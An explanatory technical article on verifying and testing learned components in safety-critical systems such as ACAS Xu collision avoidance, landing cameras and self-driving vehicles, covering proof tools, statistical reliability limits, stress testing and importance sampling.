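ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, has been one of the main test cases for tools that prove how networks behave. It uses the position, heading and speed of another aircraft to advise a turn. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), even a much reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five possible advisories.

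In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a new tool, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. For example, a property might require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Some runs took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

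A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give different advice from the table in situations they don't cover. The Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021, deals with this by keeping part of the table. They divided a reduced version of the problem, with fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes. For each box, proof tools checked whether all the advice the network could give there was consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the system stored the table entries for that box. In operation, it checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds none that apply. The combined system therefore agrees with the table throughout the region studied, and a published assurance argument for ACAS Xu relies on this agreement.

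Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a larger study of the design in August 2026. They used two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They trained the networks on every point of a grid of situations, compared each answer with the table, and stored every point where the network was wrong.

| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Points the networks get right | Size of networks and stored entries |
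|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The DLR study compares these sizes with the 4 GiB table and reports reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. However, that table belongs to the fuller ACAS X system, which has far more situations to store than the simplified systems. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. The study estimates that a more compact encoding could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. The study therefore shows that the method works, but not yet that it saves much memory. Christensen and colleagues also warn that a production version would be considerably larger.

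The 2026 guarantee is also narrower than the one from 2021. Damour and colleagues proved agreement at every position inside each box, whereas the DLR team checked only the grid points. In operation, the DLR system rounds the real situation to the nearest grid point, while the original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so the two may give different advice at some positions between grid points. If the 41 bearings in the HCAS grid are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the DLR system can treat an aircraft 4 degrees off the nose as if it were straight ahead.

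Checking every grid point is still a valid proof about the grid, because there are few enough points to check them all. This is infeasible for images, which have too many possible inputs. Both guarantees show only that the compressed system reproduces the advice in the table, not that the advice is safe.

### How much the tools can solve

Developers of proof tools compare them each year at VNN-COMP, a competition whose organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than about 94% of its guesses are right.

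*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

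An engineer with a new network shouldn't expect a 94% chance of an answer, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the people who propose a benchmark set its time limits and often filter its problems by difficulty. Almost a third of the 2026 problems came from a single benchmark, which uses small networks that classify sentences and have 30 inputs.

### Mistakes in the proof tools

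A proof tool can have bugs, like any program. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so they can mark a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Otherwise, a wrong proof still earns its 10 points.

A counterexample can be valid on one computer but not on another, because computers can round numbers differently. The organisers found such cases in 2025, so they scored the results twice. They counted 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, which made more counterexamples valid. Most of the wrong answers in both counts came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and whose developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound. Without SobolBox the totals were 7 and 58.

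The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. They recorded 955 failures for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate is an early-stage tool and had a late bug in its counterexample files. The failure counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they don't give the rate of false proofs.

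Some benchmarks test the tools on problems with known answers. SAT ReLU starts from 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. Its developer turned each puzzle into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. SoundnessBench plants counterexamples in its networks that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. Every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof pointed to a bug. These tests can expose an unsound tool, but passing them doesn't show that a tool is sound on other networks.

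With proof certificates, the tool would write out the steps of each proof so that a separate, much simpler program could check them. For the contrast network above, the certificate could list the four final regions and their bounds. The checker would confirm that the regions cover all inputs, recalculate the bounds and compare them with 1.2. The check would not depend on how the tool chose the splits, so it would catch a false proof caused by a bug in the search. The checker would still have to account for rounding on the computer that runs the network in service. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal of the competition.

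### What can be specified for a camera

Much of the work on image networks proves that a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly and independently. This covers some sensor noise and changes in brightness, but a small camera movement shifts every edge and can turn a black pixel white. If the proof allowed pixel changes large enough to include such shifts, most of the images it had to cover would be meaningless, and it would fail on those.

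Durand and colleagues define $X$ by the camera's movement instead. If the scene is flat, as a runway or a traffic sign roughly is, the value of every pixel can be calculated from the original picture and the camera's new position. Their method draws straight lines above and below the curve that shows how a pixel's value changes as the camera turns. It then shifts the lines outwards until they are certain to enclose the curve, and passes them to a proof tool.

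They applied this to a network that judges whether a runway is visible. The proof succeeded for only 16% of the test images when the camera could shift by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by up to 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds. A proof can fail even when the network is right, so the network may well give the right answer on many of the other images. Its developers also hadn't trained it to tolerate such changes. But the result falls far short of what a safety case for a landing approach would need.

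The networks in these proofs are also often smaller than those in use. The object-detection benchmark at VNN-COMP uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and replaces the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. A proof about this reduced network doesn't apply to the original detector.

With stronger assumptions, a proof can cover the position estimate itself. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train networks with a guaranteed limit on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation. The guarantee requires a flat, fully visible target of known shape and a black-and-white image in which only a limited number of pixels differ from the ideal picture. They also have to exclude orientations from which a symmetrical target looks the same as it does from somewhere quite different.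 A runway marking may meet these conditions on a clear day, but the system would need a monitor to reject images that don't.

Nobody can fully specify which images contain a pedestrian, because pedestrians have no fixed shape and may carry umbrellas, sit in wheelchairs or be half hidden behind a van. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) saw the lack of specifications as a main reason why learned components are unlikely to be as reliable as conventional software can be. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they argued that existing methods could not provide provable guarantees for systems with such components, and proposed aiming for statistical guarantees instead.

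Engineers can still start from photographs that people have labelled and prove that small changes to them don't alter the network's answer. The proof relies on the labels being right. If it shows only that the answer stays the same, a network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass. The proof also doesn't cover pedestrians who are not in the photographs. If it succeeds for 900 out of 1,000 photographs, the 90% is a measurement on a sample, and applying it to the images a car's camera will capture on the road requires statistics.

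## Statistical testing and its limits

A test on a random sample can support a claim about untested inputs, as long as the sample resembles the inputs in service. The strength of the claim depends on how many trials were run and how many failed.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a landing camera has an unknown probability $p$ of missing the runway on an approach. If approaches are independent, the chance of completing $n$ of them without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

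$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $p$ were above the limit, a run of $n$ successes would have been less than 5% likely. The test alone does not show that $p$ has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that conclusion also needs an assumption about $p$ made before the test.

The camera's target was to miss the runway on no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches, so 3,000 approaches without a miss would be enough. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 approaches, and two raise it to about 6,300.

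The target for wrong positions was stricter, at 5 in 1,000,000, and showing that it was met would take 600,000 approaches without a failure. Dividing the target between the network and its monitor doesn't by itself reduce that number. In the worked example, the network reported a wrong position in 1 approach in 2,000, and the monitor could miss at most 1% of those. Showing this requires the monitor to reject 300 wrong positions without missing any, and collecting 300 would again take 600,000 approaches. Engineers save time only if they can produce wrong positions faster than they occur in ordinary flights, for example by searching for hazardous inputs. Those wrong positions must also be as hard to detect as the ones that occur in service.

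The aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the same bound, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft.

### Why longer tests do not reach the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

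Repairing faults during the test does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

One exception is a program that runs rarely in use but quickly in tests. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

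Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair tends to improve reliability less. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a network, so engineers cannot simply carry over the failure-free hours from before the change.

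Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the target unreasonable. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software met the target. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Cheap simulation had made much longer tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging each answer could be trusted.

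According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the standard's most demanding level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to road vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby give the US rate as a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover just under 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need about 11 years. Showing that the cars are ten times safer would take ten times the distance. Fleets already in service can accumulate such distances, but even a tenfold improvement might not satisfy the public. Bloomfield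 and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present total, would be a disaster.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, with no other information, a system that has run for $n$ hours without failure has only about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without failure. Engineers usually have other information. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the test result with a prior, which is a belief held before the test. Where the prior leaves something unspecified, the calculation assumes the least favourable case.

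In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that a conventional program contains no faults. Testing it for $n$ hours without failure then supports expecting another $10n$ hours without failure. If a new system will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and the first year's record could help justify the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this year-by-year approach when it rests on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users face a greater risk, but argue that the engineers' prior confidence keeps the risk tolerable throughout.

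The test contributes less to this result than the factor of ten suggests. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty program passes the 10,000-hour test. For a program that has passed, the chance of no failure in the next 100,000 hours is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,x^{11}}{0.95 + 0.05\,x}$$

The lowest value of this expression is about 96.4%, at $x \approx 0.78$, which corresponds to a fault that causes a failure about once in 40,000 hours. Such a fault is rare enough to pass the test but could still cause a failure within the year. However, the prior alone already guaranteed 95%, so the test would do little to reveal that the engineers had been overconfident.

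A prior of this kind is also hard to justify for machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because failures of learned models are too easy to find. Engineers can instead state a belief about the failure rate. Suppose they are 90% confident, before the final test, that the landing camera misses the runway on at most 1 approach in 10,000, which is ten times better than the target. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right and just above the target of 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. After $n$ approaches without a miss, their confidence that the camera meets the target is at least

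$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}$$

With this prior, reaching 95% confidence takes about 830 approaches, compared with 3,000 without a prior. If the engineers start with 80% confidence, they need about 1,730. If they start with 50%, they need about 3,270, so the prior doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

The reduction in testing time is too small to make the strictest targets practical to test. Even with 90% confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than one per billion hours, the test would take 830 million hours.

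The 90% has to come from evidence other than the final test, such as proofs that cover part of the operational design domain, simulated approaches or the record of a similar model. For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby derive the prior by examining how engineers designed and built it. Turning such evidence into a percentage takes judgement, and there is little data to check that judgement against. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false.

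### Weighting errors by how often they occur in use

A single failure rate also hides where the failures occur. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input arises in use. If engineers divide the possible inputs into cells, the overall error rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of inputs in service that fall in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within that cell. Suppose the camera misses the runway on 1 in 5,000 clear approaches and 1 in 200 approaches in light haze. If 5% of approaches are hazy, the overall rate is 0.00044, which is better than the target of 0.001. At an airport where 20% are hazy, the same camera has a rate of 0.00116 and misses the target.

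In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use much smaller cells. They assume that inputs with different correct labels are always at least a minimum distance apart, so a cell smaller than this needs only one label. They estimate each cell's weight from the density of the collected data around it. They then draw random inputs within the cell, count the wrong answers and add up the weighted results.

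The first test used points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the square was divided into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The estimated error rate was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% with weights from the data. The second estimate was higher because many inputs fell near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its errors.

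The model's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. If the test points were a fair sample of use, both figures should measure the same thing. One possible cause of the gap is that the method labels cells containing no data by a majority vote of the model's own answers, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong counts as correct.

Images have far too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the weights from those, and test altered copies of a sample of images. This method can reverse the ranking of two networks. They trained one network on ordinary small colour photographs and another on photographs altered to cause errors (adversarial training). The ordinary network was wrong on 8.5% of unaltered test images and the adversarially trained network on 16.3%. The cell method gave error rates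 of 31.5% and 9.7% respectively. It treats all small alterations as equally likely, so its comparison is the relevant one only if the camera in service produces alterations like these.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks in a cage, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. The table shows the average precision of the vehicles' detectors on test images, a score of at most 1 that falls with missed objects and false detections.

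| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Docking cage only | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground vehicle, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| One-way sign only | 0.990 | 0.520 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification rate for the underwater vehicle despite the loss of precision. Dong and colleagues concluded that the loss for the ground vehicle was large enough to put reliability at risk. They published both vehicles' misclassification estimates as graphs, with no numerical target for comparison. They suggested basing the underwater target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but warned that data on this may be lacking. The estimates cover only whether the detector names an object correctly, not whether it finds the right position, reacts in time or keeps track of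 the object.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Laws such as the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act require evidence that high-risk systems are safe, but they set no acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority set one, along with the range of input changes the system must tolerate. The developer would then calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within that range, and the system would pass if the bound did not exceed the authority's rate.

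The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and needs no access to the network's internals. RoMA makes randomly altered copies of one image and records the network's highest score for any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

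In earlier experiments on small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not hold, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. This accuracy is useful for failure rates of a few per cent, but it does not show that the fitted curve is right for failure rates of one in a million.

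Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians despite glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They set the limit at one failure in a billion hours but report no measured failure rate. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of images in advance. For a margin $t$ and 99% confidence, that number is

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

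With $t = 10^{-9}$, this comes to $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, each with its own set of altered copies. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. With a margin of 1 in 1,000, the test still needs 2.3 million images, whereas about 4,600 independent trials without failure give the same limit with the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could cause safe models to be rejected.

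The certificate also leaves out errors on unaltered images, because gRoMA samples only images that the network classifies correctly before alteration. A detector could miss 5% of pedestrians in unaltered images and still pass. A safety argument would have to add this error rate to the certified one.

### Checking the assumptions

All of these calculations assume that the test data match the conditions in operation. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect equal amounts of data for each category, even though some categories are much rarer in use. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results, but weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the data. Operating conditions can also change after testing, for example when an airport installs new lights, so that the data no longer match them.

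The trials must also be independent. Successive images from one approach are related, so 3,000 images from two approaches provide far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Dong and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only the image in which an object first appears. Separate approaches can be related too, since a taxiway that causes errors will be there on every flight to that airport. If a test like that of Dario and colleagues, with 2,212 images of 79 runways, produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.14% counting by image and 3.8% counting by runway. The runway figure is safer if errors depend mainly on the runway.

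Wrong labels can hide failures. Suppose the people who label a pedestrian test set overlook 1 pedestrian in 100, mostly those in deep shadow, and the detector misses the same ones. The test records no misses, although the true miss rate is about 1%. More images labelled the same way would not reveal the problem. Testers could check a sample of the labels against another source, such as a laser scanner, which does not depend on daylight.

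Developers must not use the test set to choose or adjust the model. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which misses the runway on 1 approach in 1,000 on average, and test every version on 3,000 approaches. Each has a 5% chance of finishing without a miss. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developers would probably select that version and report an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, although the test gave little evidence for that limit. They can avoid this by keeping the final test data sealed until they have chosen a version, and by collecting new data if that version fails.

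## Stress tests with hazardous inputs

A good component fails so rarely that ordinary sampling turns up few failures to study. Stress testing finds failures faster by using inputs likely to cause them. Because the tester chose the inputs, the share of stress tests that fail is not the component's failure rate in service.

The two figures can differ greatly, as Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random noise, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate for that manoeuvre and that noise. When a learning algorithm chose the noise, the truck collided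 in 94.6% of 300 runs. Engineers need the chosen runs to learn which sequences of noise cause a collision so that they can fix the planner, but they can't tell from those runs how often such sequences arise.

### Graded corruptions

In the simplest stress test, a tester takes images that the component handles correctly and adds increasing amounts of fog, blur or sensor noise. At each level, the tester records whether the output is still correct and whether the monitor accepts it.

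The results are most useful when each step corresponds to something measurable in flight. For fog, a standard formula gives the new brightness of each point in the image:

$$I' = t\,I + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

Here $I$ is the point's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the point, and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. A runway 3 km away keeps 41% of its contrast when visibility is 10 km, 17% at 5 km and about 1% at 2 km. The tester needs the distance to every point because fog reduces the contrast of the far runway more than that of the ground nearby. For blur, the steps can be the number of pixels the image moves during an exposure, and for noise they can be multiples of the camera's normal noise.

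A corrupted image is a hazardous case only if it causes the network to fail. If the network still finds the runway in a foggy image, a monitor that rejects the output has raised a false alarm. If testers counted every rejected foggy image as a success, a monitor that only detects fog would get a perfect score.

*Science of Safe AI* notes that robustness research often considers only small, bounded pixel changes, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog and changes that people make to the scene. The fog formula is more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes, but it assumes uniform fog and leaves out glare around runway lights and water drops on the lens. Testers can check the formula by comparing the network's errors on simulated fog with its errors on images from real foggy approaches.

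### Faults injected into sensors

Fault injection tests what happens when a sensor, cable or memory goes wrong. The tester chooses where the fault occurs, what kind it is (a missing, late, frozen or shifted signal), when it starts and how long it lasts. The whole system then runs with the fault, and the tester records whether a monitor detects it, how quickly, and what the system does next.

For the landing camera, the tester can freeze the image in memory while the time stamp keeps changing, and confirm that the freeze check still rejects the output. The tester can also try less obvious faults, such as one that repeats each image only once. The check would accept the output in that case, because it rejects the output only after three identical images in a row. The tester then has to find out whether guidance from slightly old images is still accurate enough.

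Warner and colleagues added noise after the sensor, to the position that the truck's planner receives. Along the road, the typical error was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They treated this noise as the worst that a specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor, and argued that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the tests suggest.

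The argument is sound for the size of the errors but weaker for their pattern over time. A misaligned sensor can shift every vehicle's measured position a metre to the left for minutes at a time. The noise model scores each moment's error separately, so it assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of errors in the same direction.

### Searching for failing scenarios

Corruptions and injected faults cover conditions that somebody thought of. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm searches a simulator for failures and favours the more probable ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The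 search has four steps:

1. The simulator sets up an encounter from a statistical model of real traffic, which researchers built from radar records.
2. At each step, the algorithm chooses how the pilots fly. When ACAS X issues an instruction to climb or descend, the simulated pilots obey it after five seconds.
3. At the end of the encounter, the algorithm receives a score.
4. It uses the scores to decide which choices to repeat or vary, and runs the encounter again, up to 2,000 times.

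The score is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if a near mid-air collision occurs} \\ -d & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the pilots' actions at step $t$, $R$ is a reward for finding a failure, and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance guides the search before it has found any failure, since a closer pass scores better. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the scenarios that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest.

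The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft that ACAS X had told to climb was then below the other. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to give all three the same instruction, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

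The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a collision, not the rate at which collisions occur. A later prototype had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters drawn at random from the same traffic model. For the other 82 encounters in the search, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one. Even so, finding a failure is usually easier than proving that none exists. In the workflow that Bensalem and colleagues describe, proof tools run only after a search for failures has found none.

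### Recovering the true failure rate

Importance sampling also makes dangerous inputs more common, but it corrects for this afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. After $n$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failure on an input that is 50 times as common in the test as in service therefore counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

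Suppose 1% of approaches are in haze, and a tester simulates 10,000 approaches with haze in half of them:

| Condition | Share in service | Share in test | Weight | Runways missed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 300 of 5,000 | 6.00 |
| Clear air | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 of 5,000 | 1.98 |

The raw failure rate is 301 in 10,000, or 3%, which is 30 times the camera's target of 1 in 1,000. The weighted total is 7.98, so the estimated rate in service is 0.8 in 1,000, which meets the target.

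This estimate is less certain than one might expect from 301 failures, because the single miss in clear air counts as much as 99 misses in haze. If there had been three misses in clear air by chance, the estimate would have been 0.0012 and the camera would have failed. The tester should do more of the runs in clear air. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the choice of test distribution as the critical part of the method. The distribution must also give some probability to every input that could cause a failure in service. A tester who simulated only haze would get an estimate of 0.0006 and no warning that it left out the misses in clear air.

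Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to automated driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, most cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a trained adversary makes one nearby car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. If it raises the probability of cutting in from 0.0001 to 0.2, the test's weight falls by a factor of 2,000. They trained the adversary only on dangerous moments, which made up about 0.2% of all simulated steps in their basic highway test.

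In this test, each drive covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1 in 310 drives with the adversary and 1 in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the adversarial tests gave the same crash rate as the ordinary ones, within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives with the adversary and 190 million without it.

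Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, using software to add virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each. That is too many to drive as a check, so confidence in the track estimates depends on the earlier agreement in simulation. The method can also fail without an obvious sign. When the adversary learned only from situations that its own current behaviour produced, the test underestimated the crash rate, which the researchers detected by comparing it with the ordinary simulation.

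The same research group has since tested Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in simulated city traffic, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The group also tested the system in 14 kinds of driving situation, such as unprotected left turns, and it passed 6. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of the runs. This figure also does not apply to ordinary streets, because the test deliberately included many difficult crossings. During testing, the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

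### Testing the verifier

Testers can measure a verifier's miss rate by seeding, which means giving it known hazardous cases along with correct ones and counting how many of the hazardous cases it accepts. The hazardous cases should include errors the component has made, since invented errors may be easier to detect.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a test of driving world models on real crashes. These models generate video of what would happen if a car followed a planned path, so they can serve as verifiers that reject paths leading to a crash. The researchers took 100 crashes recorded by dashboard cameras and gave each model a single image from about half a second before the impact, together with the path the car had taken. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in only 9 and 12 of the 100 cases.

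The researchers trained a new model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving. It generated the crash in 86 of 100 cases, a miss rate of 14% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 22%). It also generated a crash in 4 of 50 similar clips without one, a false alarm rate of 8% (about 3% to 19%). The test crashes were not in its training data but came from the same collection, so the researchers also tested the models on a van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model favoured braking in all 30 images, while Vista did so in 30% of them. However, the images came from only six trials, and six trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

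Suppose a monitor must have a miss rate below 5%. By the formula for runs without failures, 59 independent hazardous cases without a miss are enough to show this with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. A larger test can allow some misses:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a monitor with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
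| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

A monitor that comfortably meets the requirement is therefore more likely to fail the 59-case test than to pass it. The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding more after each disappointing result would give a bad monitor several chances to pass.

Each hazard needs its own set of cases, because a low overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one hazard. Suppose a monitor rejects all 180 cases in which the network mistook a taxiway for the runway, but misses 8 of 20 in which it found the wrong runway. The overall miss rate is only 4%, but the rate for wrong runways is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%.

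The cases used to set the monitor's threshold must not appear in the final test, just as a model's test data must stay out of its development. Close copies of a case must all go in the same set. If one taxiway appears in ten levels of fog, all ten images must be used either to set the threshold or in the final test.

### How far to trust the simulator

A simulator that makes dangerous situations end well will make a bad planner look safe. In the scenes where Vista and GEM failed to generate the crash, the car often slowed or left its planned path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The researchers attribute these failures to training data in which almost every dangerous moment ends safely.

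Simulators built to produce crashes can make traffic unrealistically dangerous. In *CrashDojo* (2026), a simulator that draws on accident data, the tested car collided in 177 of 300 runs, but other vehicles collided with each other in 200. A planner that fails in the middle of a pile-up may have a real fault, or it may have faced a scene that would not occur on a real road.

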